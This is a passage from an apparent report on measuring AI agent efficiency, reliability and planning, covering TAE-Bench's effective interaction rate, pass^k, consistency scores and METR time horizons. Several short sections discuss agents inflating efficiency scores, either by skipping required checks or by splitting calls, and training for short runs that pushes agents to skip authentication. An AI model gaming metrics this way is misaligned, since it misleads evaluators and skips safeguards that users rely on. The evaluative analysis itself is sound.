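On new tasks, the formula correctly predicted people's choices for 91% of the pairs in which the runs differed in messages. When only the number of tool calls differed, it was right half the time, because people preferred the run with fewer calls in 11 pairs and the run with more calls in the other 11. Their choices were not random, since a second person who judged 23 such pairs agreed with the first on 78% of them. The formula agreed with one person on 52% and with the other on 61%. People could often tell which run was more efficient, but they did not judge this by the number of calls. Some of the extra calls were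 wrong guesses about where a restaurant was, while others might be checks of the travel time from several pickup points. To separate the two, an evaluator has to look at what each call achieved.

### How TAE-Bench decides which calls were needed

The 191 tasks in TAE-Bench come from fields such as finance, law, science and engineering, and the materials include documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In the 148 routine tasks, the agent applies given rules, such as a reimbursement policy to a set of receipts. In the 43 strategy tasks, it has to work out something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models in one harness with the same 27 tools, and kept one run per model and task.

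Three people first solved each task independently. The team then pooled their findings into an evidence graph. Each node is a fact, a rule, an intermediate result or a required state, with a check that code can perform. Links show which nodes support which. In one receipt audit, the contents of receipt C04 and the policy's rule on alcohol together support the conclusion that claim C04 is for alcohol. The check accepts the receipt's contents whether the agent views the image or runs text recognition, but it does not accept the same amount from a different receipt. The 191 graphs have 11,846 nodes, or about 62 per task.

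Liu and colleagues put the cost of building the benchmark at about $12,000, or $63 per task, including task design, annotation and evaluation. Even if all of that had gone to the 573 human solutions, it would come to only $21 each, so the figure probably omits much of the researchers' own time. A company planning something similar would probably need a larger budget.

Code then labels every call in a run, apart from the final submission of the answer:

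1. A call that fails is an error.
2. A call that uses the same tool and the same arguments as an earlier successful call is a repeat.
3. A call that is the first to satisfy one or more nodes earns direct credit.
4. A call earns preparatory credit if a credited call later used what it produced. An example is a call that writes a script, when a later call runs the script and finds a needed total.
5. Any other call is redundant.

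A script that the agent never runs earns nothing, and a call that satisfies five nodes still counts as one credited call. The effective interaction rate (EIR) of a run is then:

EIR = credited calls / all calls

A model's EIR is the average over its successful runs, with equal weight for each task.

On one task, for example, Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both gave the correct answer, so both runs get full marks on the outcome check. Two of Sol's three steps brought new evidence, which gives an EIR of 67%. DeepSeek also had two such steps, but it took 15 in total, so its EIR was 13%. A count of calls shows that DeepSeek made five times as many, and EIR also reflects that the additional twelve brought no credited evidence. If one agent had produced both runs, its EIR would be 40%, the average of the two rates, even though only 4 of its 18 calls (22%) brought credited evidence. Weighting the runs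 equally keeps a few very long ones from dominating the result.

The table has a selection of the results. The average number of calls includes failed runs, while EIR does not.

| Model | Strategy tasks solved (of 43) | Calls | EIR | Routine tasks solved (of 148) | Calls | EIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28 | 26.2 | 52% | 138 | 14.7 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 28 | 62.4 | 34% | 134 | 32.9 | 51% |
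| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 | 34.2 | 46% | 130 | 17.8 | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22 | 23.9 | 61% | 138 | 14.9 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18 | 22.6 | 55% | 99 | 15.7 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18 | 92.7 | 22% | 120 | 50.8 | 37% |

Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, so their success rates are equal. But Kimi averaged 62.4 calls, compared with 26.2 for Astra, and used about five times as many tokens.

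### What the effective interaction rate misses

All 27 models had a lower EIR on strategy tasks than on routine ones. Some of this gap is probably due to wasted calls, but some may be due to exploration that earns no credit in the graph. On a geometry puzzle, Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate shapes and compared each with the picture until it found the one that fitted. It solved the puzzle in 35 calls, but only eight earned credit. Agents often find the right candidate by testing wrong ones, and those tests may not satisfy any node in the graph.

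Double-checking has the same problem. If an agent reads the total on a smudged receipt by eye and then confirms it with text recognition, the second call counts as redundant because it finds no new fact, unless the graph lists the confirmation as a requirement.

An agent can also score well on EIR while skipping a required check. In the three refund runs described at the start, if each step takes one call, the careful agent makes four calls and scores 100%. The agent with twelve extra lookups scores 4/16, or 25%. The agent that never checks eligibility makes three calls and also scores 100%, because its run counts as a success. EIR should therefore be used with a test of required steps, such as the conditions that Lin and colleagues attach to each action.

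An agent can raise its EIR while making more calls. An agent with five useful calls and five useless ones scores 50%. If it splits the useful work into 20 smaller calls that each find one new fact, and still makes the five useless ones, it scores 20/25, or 80%.

There is also the question of whether the code assigns credit correctly. People reviewed every graph, and the team tested the checks on valid alternatives and on deliberately wrong cases. But these steps test the graphs, and not the labels that the code gives to the calls in new runs. For that, the appendix to *Beyond Task Success* sets out a separate audit. Two reviewers label every call in a run without seeing the automatic labels, and settle their disagreements. The audit then measures two errors:

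miss rate = useful calls without credit / all useful calls

false-credit rate = useless calls with credit / all useless calls

Liu and colleagues would accept a miss rate of up to 10%, but they set no limit for false credit and report no results from such an audit. The accuracy of EIR is therefore unknown. If 60% of an agent's calls are useful and the code misses a tenth of those useful calls, the measured EIR is 54%. A six-point error could easily account for a difference of four or five points, but not for the gap between Astra and DeepSeek.

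The error may also vary with an agent's style. The code recognizes preparatory work only in certain kinds of Python and shell commands, so it could undercount this work for agents that rely mostly on scripts. The results show no simple penalty for using code, however. On 93 tasks that six models all solved, Qwen3.8-Max used code for 49% of its calls and had an EIR of 54%, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro used code for 34% and had an EIR of 53%. Still, an evaluator who builds evidence graphs should run the audit on a few dozen trajectories from each agent before comparing the agents.

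### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Averages over successful runs can also mislead because agents succeed on different tasks. Suppose one agent solves ten easy tasks with five calls each. A second agent does the same, but also solves ten hard tasks with 25 calls each. The second agent averages 15 calls per success, three times as many as the first, even though it was just as efficient on the easy tasks and solved twice as many tasks overall.

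Comparing two agents only on the tasks that both solved avoids this problem. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged about four more calls than Claude Sonnet 5.5 over all 191 tasks, including failures. On 91 tasks that both of them and the smaller Haiku 5.5 solved, the difference was less than one call (14.5 against 13.8). Sonnet also had a higher EIR on strategy tasks, but that figure came from a different and smaller set of successes. On the shared tasks, Opus was slightly ahead, with 76.5% against 75.3%.

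Liu and colleagues report several matched pairs:

| Pair | Tasks both solved | Calls per task | Difference in calls (95% interval) | Difference in EIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.2 and 18.9 | −3.8 (−4.8 to −2.8) | +8.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash | 105 | 16.4 and 36.0 | −19.5 (−22.3 to −16.9) | +28.9 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro and Kimi-K3 | 127 | 27.0 and 29.7 | −2.8 (−5.3 to 0.0) | −2.6 points |
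| Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | 26.6 and 26.8 | −0.3 (−2.4 to 2.1) | +4.0 points |

Gemini 4 Argon clearly improves on the earlier model on both measures. The Kimi result is less certain. The newer Kimi model makes fewer calls, but a slightly smaller share of them earns credit. Excluding the 5% of tasks where it reduces calls the most, the reduction shrinks from 2.8 calls to 0.6. The two Qwen models make about the same number of calls.

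Matched comparison is also biased, because the tasks that both agents solve tend to be easy. Of the 91 tasks in the Claude comparison, 83 were routine, so it provides little evidence of how efficiently either model handles strategy tasks. The bias grows with the number of agents. Only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models, so it is better to compare agents in pairs and state how many tasks both agents solved.

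It also leaves out failed runs, which are expensive. For every model on TAE-Bench, failed runs took more calls and more rounds on average than successful ones, and for a typical model they took about twice as many rounds. Kimi-K3.1-Pro failed 15% of its tasks but spent 44% of its tokens on them. The older Kimi-K3 failed 31% and spent 77%. The failed tasks were also harder, so failure alone doesn't explain the gap, but the operator pays the bill either way. A simple way to include this cost is:

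cost per solved task = total cost of all runs / number of tasks solved

On the strategy tasks this comes to about 40 calls per solved task for Astra and 96 for Kimi-K3.1-Pro.

Reports should also list the resources used in failed runs separately, with the reason each run ended. An agent that gives up quickly uses few resources when it fails, while another may keep trying until it hits a limit, perhaps on a step that is impossible. Which of the two MiMo models used more rounds depended on how their failed runs ended. The larger model used more on 52 tasks that both failed (62 against 44), but fewer on the eight of these where both submitted a wrong answer (87 against 97).

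### Measuring what a tool adds

An evidence graph takes a lot of human work. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, propose a measure that does without one. The marginal utility of a tool call is the change it makes to the agent's chance of success:

marginal utility = chance of success after the call − chance of success before it

Tool efficiency is then the share of calls with a marginal utility above zero. In principle, this handles the cases that EIR gets wrong. For example, a second look at a smudged receipt counts as useful if it makes a correct answer more likely, even though it finds no new fact.

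The direct way to measure how much each tool call helps is to stop a run before and after the call and let the agent continue many times from each point. A run with 15 calls has 16 such points, so 20 continuations from each would take 320 runs. Even then, if the agent succeeds about half the time, the standard error of each difference in success rate would be about 16 percentage points, too large to detect most useful calls. Iskandar and Gamez instead showed GPT-5.4 the trajectory before and after each call and asked only whether the call had raised the chance of success. This avoids the extra runs but relies on the model's judgment instead of measured success rates.

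To test the idea, they gave agents 25 tasks that involved finding and repairing faults in software. The agents had three optional sources of information: the software's logs, the developers' chat and the project's tickets. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, the judge rated 52 of 79 log searches as useful, but only 7 of 49 chat searches and 23 of 76 ticket searches. The researchers then removed tools and ran the tasks again:

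| Tools available | Tasks solved, GPT-5.3-Codex | Tasks solved, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tool efficiency, GPT-5.3-Codex | Tool efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, chat and tickets | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| None of the three | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 | – | – |

Removing the chat and the tickets did no visible harm, but also removing the logs led each agent to complete three or four fewer tasks. The judge's ratings predicted this pattern. With only 25 tasks, a difference of three or four could be due to chance, although the researchers report consistent results when they ran each set twice.

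The rise in tool efficiency is also less impressive than it looks, because it happened only when the agents could no longer make calls to the two tools that the judge rated poorly. Neither agent searched the logs noticeably better. GPT-5.3-Codex made useful log searches 66% of the time with all three tools and 67% with logs alone, while Gemini did so 55% and 53% of the time. The reduction in calls is still worthwhile, as GPT-5.3-Codex made 204 calls to the three optional tools when it had them all and 87 when it had only the logs.

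The measure is therefore better suited to deciding which tools to offer than to ranking agents, and even then it should be used with care. Iskandar and Gamez rate a tool by subtracting its useless calls from its useful ones, which gives a small gain the same weight as a decisive one. A tool that supplies a crucial clue in one call and nothing useful in five others would score −4, yet removing it could make the agent fail the task. Removing a tool and running the tasks again is a good safeguard, but it is harder to apply to tools that change something, such as the one that edits the code, because the agent often can't do the task without them. Iskandar and Gamez did not test any such tools.

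### When developers train for short runs

Efficiency measures become harder to interpret once developers train models to score well on them, as some already do. The training behind *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a family of models from the Chinese company Xiaomi, compares several solutions to the same task and steers the model towards the shorter and more token-efficient ones. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, penalizes repeated searches even when the final answer is correct. It also gives no reward to any run that makes several calls in one round. A model trained under that rule will tend to make its calls one at a time, so it may need many more rounds than Terra for the same receipts. The extra rounds would reflect the training rule more than the model's judgement about the task.

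The greater risk is that a model learns to skip useful work. Li and Shi (2026) point out in *RLVP* that rewarding only the outcome can't teach an agent to complete a required authentication, because skipping it often improves apparent success. A bonus for short runs would increase the incentive to skip it. Han and colleagues warn that similar pressure may lead agents that talk to customers to stop asking questions that would have led to better service.

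The strength of these effects is not yet clear. MiMo-V2.6-Pro was trained to prefer short solutions, but it still averaged 38 calls on the routine tasks of TAE-Bench, more than twice as many as Astra. Nobody can tell how many calls the training eliminated, or which ones, without a version of the model trained in the same way but with no preference for short solutions.

When a new version of an agent makes fewer calls, the evaluator should therefore check which calls it dropped. On the tasks that both MiMo models solved, the larger model made about as many credited calls as the smaller one (14.8 against 15.2) but far fewer redundant ones, as we should expect from a real gain in efficiency. Some of those redundant calls may have been double-checking, though, so somebody still needs to read a sample of the runs. The evaluator should also count how often each version skips a required check, and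 treat shorter runs as an improvement only if the new version doesn't skip more of them.

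## Measuring reliability over repeated runs

An agent that completes a task today may fail the same task tomorrow, with the same instructions, tools and data. An evaluator can measure this by running each task several times and counting the successes. Two standard measures summarize the counts:

pass@*k* = the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds

pass^*k* = the chance that all *k* runs succeed

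When *k* is 1, both equal the success rate. As *k* grows, pass@*k* rises and pass^*k* falls.

The choice between pass@*k* and pass^*k* depends on what happens after a failed run. If an agent writes a program and good tests can identify a working version, the user can ask for five versions and keep one that passes, so pass@5 is the right measure. A shop whose agent pays refunds needs pass^*k*, because it can't discard a bad run after the money has gone.

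### Two agents that both average 60%

Suppose a test has ten tasks. A steady agent always solves the same six and fails the other four. An erratic agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on each run.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| pass^2 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| pass@2 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| pass@5 | 0.60 | 0.99 |

The erratic agent's figures for five runs are 0.6⁵ = 0.08 and 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99. One run per task can't distinguish the two agents, since each would probably show about six successes, but they need different handling. The steady agent's owner can find out which four tasks it fails and give those to a person. The erratic agent has no tasks it reliably completes, but if somebody can check its work, five tries will nearly always produce at least one good result.

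### Estimating both measures from a few runs

An evaluator doesn't know an agent's true chance on a task, only that *c* of *n* runs succeeded. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google benchmark of simple questions, use the standard estimators:

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* runs out of *n*, and it is zero when *n* is less than *k*. The formulas give the share of all possible groups of *k* recorded runs that contain at least one success (pass@*k*) or only successes (pass^*k*). Suppose an agent succeeds on five of six runs and *k* is 4. There are 15 groups of four, and five of them leave out the failed run, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group contains a success, so pass@4 is 100%. The evaluator calculates both measures for each task and then averages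 each over the tasks.

Raising each task's observed success rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the true pass^5 is 0.03, but with five runs per task this method gives 0.11 on average. The estimator above gives 0.03 on average.

The other shortcut is to raise the overall success rate to the power *k*, which is right only if every task is equally hard for the agent. It would give the steady agent a pass^5 of 0.08 instead of 0.60. Real agents fall in between. In the τ-bench runs by Cao and colleagues, Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 40% of airline runs. With this shortcut, its pass^4 would be 2.6%, but it actually succeeded in all four runs on 18% of tasks.

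### How the Princeton study measured consistency

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors, five times each, for a total of 955 runs. (Further runs with injected faults and reworded instructions measured robustness.)

Where the provider allowed it, the researchers set the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely one. Results still varied from run to run because busy servers do the arithmetic in slightly different ways, which leads to different rounding. Many agents work best at a higher temperature, so the study may overestimate how consistent they would be in practice.

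The study has three kinds of consistency measure, all on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent.

**Outcome consistency** measures whether the agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. If *p* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, the task scores (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if all runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

**Trajectory consistency** measures whether the agent takes the same steps in each run, and it has two versions. The distribution version compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs. The sequence version counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one run into the other, and divides by the length of the longer run. Suppose the agent looks up the account, the charges and the eligibility in one run and then pays the refund, but in another run looks up the eligibility before the charges. The mix of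 actions is identical, so the distribution score is 1. Two of the four actions need replacing, so the sequence score is 0.5.

**Resource consistency** measures how much cost, time and the number of calls vary between successful runs. For each resource, the researchers divide the standard deviation by the mean. They then average these ratios to get *v*, and the score is e^(−*v*). An agent whose runs cost 20 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 5 cents, has a cost ratio of 0.25. If the average ratio across all the resources is also 0.25, the agent scores 0.78.

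On the leaderboard of Princeton University's tracker, outcome consistency ranges from 0.55 to 0.87 and resource consistency from 0.68 to 0.81. A resource score of 0.68 means the standard deviation of resource use is typically almost 40% of the mean, which makes budgeting difficult. Costs varied more on GAIA than on τ-bench, probably because agents that browse the open web can take many different routes. For most models, costs also became less predictable as the GAIA tasks got harder.

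Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

All 15 agents were more consistent in the distribution of their actions than in the sequence, with average scores of 0.84 and 0.70. They chose similar actions in each run but in a different order, a pattern that Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when" and see as a sign of unstable planning.

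But the two scores don't establish this by themselves. The sequence score can never be higher than the distribution score, because any difference in the mix of actions is also a difference between the sequences. Suppose one run takes actions A, B, C and D, and another takes A, B, C and C. Nothing has changed order, but the distribution score is 0.84 and the sequence score is 0.75. More than half of the reported gap could therefore arise without any reordering. Where order doesn't matter, as with the three lookups before a refund, a low sequence score isn't a fault and matters mainly to people who have to audit the runs.

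### The error in the first outcome formula

The study's preprint used a different formula for outcome consistency. It divided the variance of a task's results by *p*(1 − *p*), the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. It used the sample variance, which estimates a population's variance from a small sample and equals *p*(1 − *p*) × *K*/(*K* − 1) for *K* runs.

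*p*(1 − *p*) therefore cancels out. With five runs, every task with mixed results has a ratio of 5/4 and a score of −0.25, which the software raised to 0. A task with four successes out of five scored the same as one with three. Four readers pointed out the mistake, and the researchers replaced the formula before final publication.

| Successes in five runs | First formula | Corrected formula | Estimated pass^2 |
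|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The tracker's account blames the choice of variance, but the divisor was also wrong. With the plain variance *p*(1 − *p*), the old ratio would have been exactly 1 and every mixed task would still have scored 0. The corrected formula divides the plain variance by 0.25, the largest variance that any pass-or-fail task can have:

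1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²

### Two remaining problems with the score

The corrected score is still too high when there are few runs. If *p* now stands for the agent's true chance on a task, the expected score is:

(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

The second term arises because a few runs can agree by chance. An agent that succeeds half the time should score 0, but it scores an average of 0.2 over five runs, 0.1 over ten and 0.05 over 20. The erratic agent described above should score 0.04 but would average about 0.23 over five runs.

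Rabanser and colleagues chose this version deliberately, because they wanted to describe the runs they had observed and not to estimate the agent's underlying behaviour. That is reasonable as long as everyone uses five runs, but a study with ten runs would report lower scores for the same agents. An evaluator can remove the bias from the average score *S* over all tasks:

corrected score = (*K* × *S* − 1)/(*K* − 1)

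When *K* is 5, this turns 0.20 into 0 and 0.80 into 0.75. Some individual tasks will get negative values, which the evaluator should keep, because raising them to zero would bring the bias back.

The other problem is that an agent that consistently fails gets as high a consistency score as one that consistently succeeds. The weakest agent on the tracker's leaderboard succeeds on 16.7% of runs, but its outcome consistency is 0.80, higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents, because it mostly fails the same tasks every time.

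Pass^*k* makes the difference obvious. If the leaderboard averages success and consistency over the same runs, a reader can work out pass^2 from the two:

pass^2 = success rate − (1 − *S*)/4 × *K*/(*K* − 1)

For the weakest agent this gives 10%. The most accurate agent, with a success rate of 80.0% and a consistency of 0.85, gets 75%. Their consistency scores differ by only 0.05, but the most accurate agent is about seven times as likely to solve a task twice in a row. A report that gives outcome consistency should therefore also give pass^*k*, or at least the shares of tasks that the agent solved always, sometimes and never.

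### Whether an agent's confidence is informative

An unreliable agent is easier to use if it can tell when it has probably failed, because a person can then check those runs. Rabanser and colleagues computed three scores from the confidence each agent stated after its runs.

To measure confidence calibration, the researchers group the runs by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap, weighted by group size. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score, which combines the two, is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

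An agent can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose two agents each succeed on 60 of 100 runs:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% after every run | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90% after each success, 80% after each failure | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The agent that always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which runs to check. The other agent is badly overconfident, yet its owner could catch all 40 failures by sending every run below 85% to a person. Their Brier scores are almost equal, so someone choosing which runs to check should look at discrimination.

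On the leaderboard, calibration ranges from 0.36 to 0.93 and discrimination only from 0.54 to 0.75. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially in the Claude family, but discrimination on GAIA has stayed flat or got worse. On τ-bench, setting aside the least confident runs helped modestly for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, but for most other models it worked no better than setting aside runs at random.

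Some of the gain in calibration may come from higher success rates. An agent that reports 85% confidence after every run has a calibration of 0.43 if it succeeds 28% of the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 80% of the time, even though it is no better at judging its own work in the second case.

### Whether capable agents are reliable anyway

These measures are useful while agents are imperfect, because two agents with equal success rates can still differ in how consistently they behave. An agent that always succeeded would also be perfectly consistent, which would make the measures redundant. Rabanser and colleagues accept this, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that researchers will keep designing harder tests.

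Their own leaderboard partly supports the objection. The four agents with the highest success rates, from 74.6% to 80.0%, also have the four highest scores for both outcome consistency and overall reliability. The relation is weak lower down, where ten agents with success rates between 27.6% and 71.1% have outcome consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.73, in no clear order. Discrimination doesn't rise with success rate, since the agent with the highest success rate scores 0.54, tied for the lowest on the leaderboard.

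The study's main conclusion is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. This comparison of accuracy with reliability is hard to interpret, though, because the overall reliability score is an average of consistency, the Brier score and robustness. Most models score close to 1 on two of the three parts of robustness, so robustness has little room to rise, whatever the model's accuracy. Comparing the success rate with pass^*k* is fairer because both are shares of tasks.

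Kelly and colleagues do this for 18 models. Their test has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The strictest measure is the estimated chance that a model gets all four variants right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The table shows the five models that did best on this measure, and Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison.

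| Model | One try | Same question, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models score 96% to 98% on one try and average 86% on the strictest measure. Asking the same question four times lowers their scores by only 0.3 to 1.9 points, and the rest of the drop appears when they must also get the other three variants right. A model that always answers one variant wrongly fails the whole family, even though it is perfectly consistent. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always answered wrongly, and the other half comes from questions that it answered correctly only some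 of the time.

The objection is strong if the goal is to rank models. Ranking the 18 models by one try gives almost the same order as ranking them by whole families. Only two neighbouring pairs change places, and the models in each pair differ by at most 1.5 points on both measures. A buyer who only wants the best model would learn little from the extra runs.

A buyer deciding whether a model can work unattended would learn much more from the family score than from the single-try score. Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. The family score can't be calculated from the single-try score. If all 16 answers were independent, Astra's single-try score of 97.8% would give a family score of 70%, but it actually scores 92.4% because its errors are concentrated on a few questions.

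These results probably understate how well the models handle easy questions in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. The models also answered in a single reply without tools, so the results are weak evidence about agents, which have many more chances to go wrong. Requiring repeated success can by itself lower an agent's score far more. In the retail tasks that Cao and colleagues ran, GPT-5's score fell by 21 points when a task counted only if all four attempts succeeded.

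### Why METR's 80% time horizon is a different measure

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, estimates how long a task can be before an agent's predicted success rate falls to 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. METR runs each agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates success to task length. Most of the tasks are software tasks.

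GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to METR results quoted in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Newer models have much longer horizons. Blockchain News reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. METR added that model to its page in May 2026 and, on the same day, added a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In January 2026 the set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a November 2026 update added much longer tasks.

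An 80% horizon of 25 minutes means that the agent's success rate averages 80% over different tasks of about that length, not that it completes each one on four runs out of five, so the steady agent and the erratic agent could have the same horizon. GPT-5 was more like the steady agent in METR's repeated runs. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its pass^6 on these tasks was therefore about 0.33 and its pass@6 about 0.67. With a 50% chance of success on every run, they would have been 0.02 and 0.98.

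The gap between the two horizons is also a poor guide to reliability, because difficulty for AI doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in this range, so a slightly different success rate could change the horizon a lot.

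METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### How many tasks and runs to use

The right number depends on how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks. Let *T* be the number of tasks and *n* the number of runs on each. Let *B* be the variance of the agent's chance of success between tasks, and *W* the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error of the success rate is then:

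√((*B* + *W*/*n*)/*T*)

Extra runs shrink only the part that comes from *W*, while extra tasks shrink both parts. The next table shows how many tasks are needed to measure a success rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

| Agent | 1 run per task | 5 runs per task | 20 runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady (all variance between tasks) | 369 | 369 | 369 |
| Half and half | 369 | 222 | 194 |
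| Erratic (all variance between runs) | 369 | 74 | 19 |

For the half-and-half agent, running each task five times reduces the number of tasks needed from 369 to 222 but raises the total number of runs from 369 to 1,110. An evaluator who wants only the success rate therefore needs fewer runs when adding tasks than when repeating them, provided that good tasks are available.

Repeated runs can add little precision to a measured success rate, as the results of Kelly and colleagues show. GPT-6.2 Astra gave 3,264 answers, but its success rate has a margin of error of ±1.5 points, about what 370 independent answers would give. If all the answers had been independent, the margin would have been about ±0.5 points. They were not, because repeated answers to the same question are mostly alike and the variants in a family are related.

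Measuring pass^*k* takes at least *k* runs per task. With exactly *k* runs, each task counts as either 1 or 0, and if *q* is the resulting average, the 95% margin is about:

±1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*T*)

When *q* is near one half, the margin is ±19 points for the 26 clean τ-bench tasks and ±8 points for GAIA's 165 tasks. A margin of ±5 points requires 385 tasks. Running each task a few more than *k* times reduces the error slightly. For Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 136 question families, the formula predicts a margin of ±6.7 points, and Kelly and colleagues report ±6.4. When every task passes or every task fails, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. Kelly and colleagues use a Wilson interval in these cases, which for a score of 136 out of 136 runs from 97.3% to 100%.

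These margins apply when generalizing to other tasks of the same kind. A company that cares only about its own 26 procedures, and has tested all of them, can leave out *B*. With five runs of each procedure, this narrows the margin for the half-and-half agent's success rate from ±15 points to ±6.

For a single critical task, five successes in five runs are weak evidence of reliability. An agent with a true success rate of 55% would succeed all five times about one time in twenty. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 90%, an agent needs 29 successes in a row, and it needs 299 to show that the rate is at least 99%. These calculations assume that the runs are independent, so each run should start from a fresh copy of the data.

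In theory, METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model take about a day, but the process usually takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs. An evaluator with a limited budget could start with five runs on every task, then add runs only for the tasks that matter most. If evaluators publish the number of successes on each task, readers can compute pass@*k* and pass^*k* for any *k* up to the number of runs.

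## Measuring whether plans hold up when something goes wrong

Repeated runs show how much an agent varies while its surroundings stay the same. Once the agent is in use, the surroundings change too.

People tend to put the agent's success or failure in such cases down to its "planning". The word can refer to the plan the agent writes, to the benefit of following that plan, or to the agent's ability to change course when the plan stops working. Each needs its own test:

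| What to measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Quality of the written plan | Before the run, check that each step names a real tool, has valid arguments and relies only on facts that earlier steps will supply |
| Benefit of following the plan | Run the same tasks with and without it, and compare success and cost |
| Replanning | Break something the plan relies on, leave another way to the goal open, and count how often the agent finds it |

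An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For the duplicate charge, "look up the charges, check eligibility, pay the refund" is a good plan. But it may not help, because a capable agent would take those steps anyway, and it doesn't show what the agent will do when the eligibility service is down.

### How far a run gets before its first invalid call

Rezaeian and colleagues used a model to check plans for tools that don't exist, arguments that don't fit, unmet preconditions and values that no earlier step supplies. The model sent faulty plans back for revision. The study's main measure, prefix executability, applies to the calls the agent then makes, not to the text of the plan. A prefix is an opening part of a run, such as the first call or the first two calls. It is executable if the environment accepts every call in it.

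Suppose a run has six calls, and the third tries to delete a contact without the contact's ID. The first two prefixes are executable and the other four are not, so the first error comes at depth 3 and the run scores 2/6, or 33%. If the agent then looks up the ID and deletes the contact, the run still counts as a success. The recovery rate is the share of runs that succeed among those with an invalid call.

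The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on 200 function-calling tasks:

| Agent | Success rate | Runs with no invalid call | Runs with an invalid call | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 61% | 69% | 61 | 0% |
| Plan written but not enforced | 78% | 78% | 44 | 0% |
| Unchecked plan enforced | 94% | 47% | 106 | 88% |
| Checked plan enforced | 94% | 94% | 12 | 0% |

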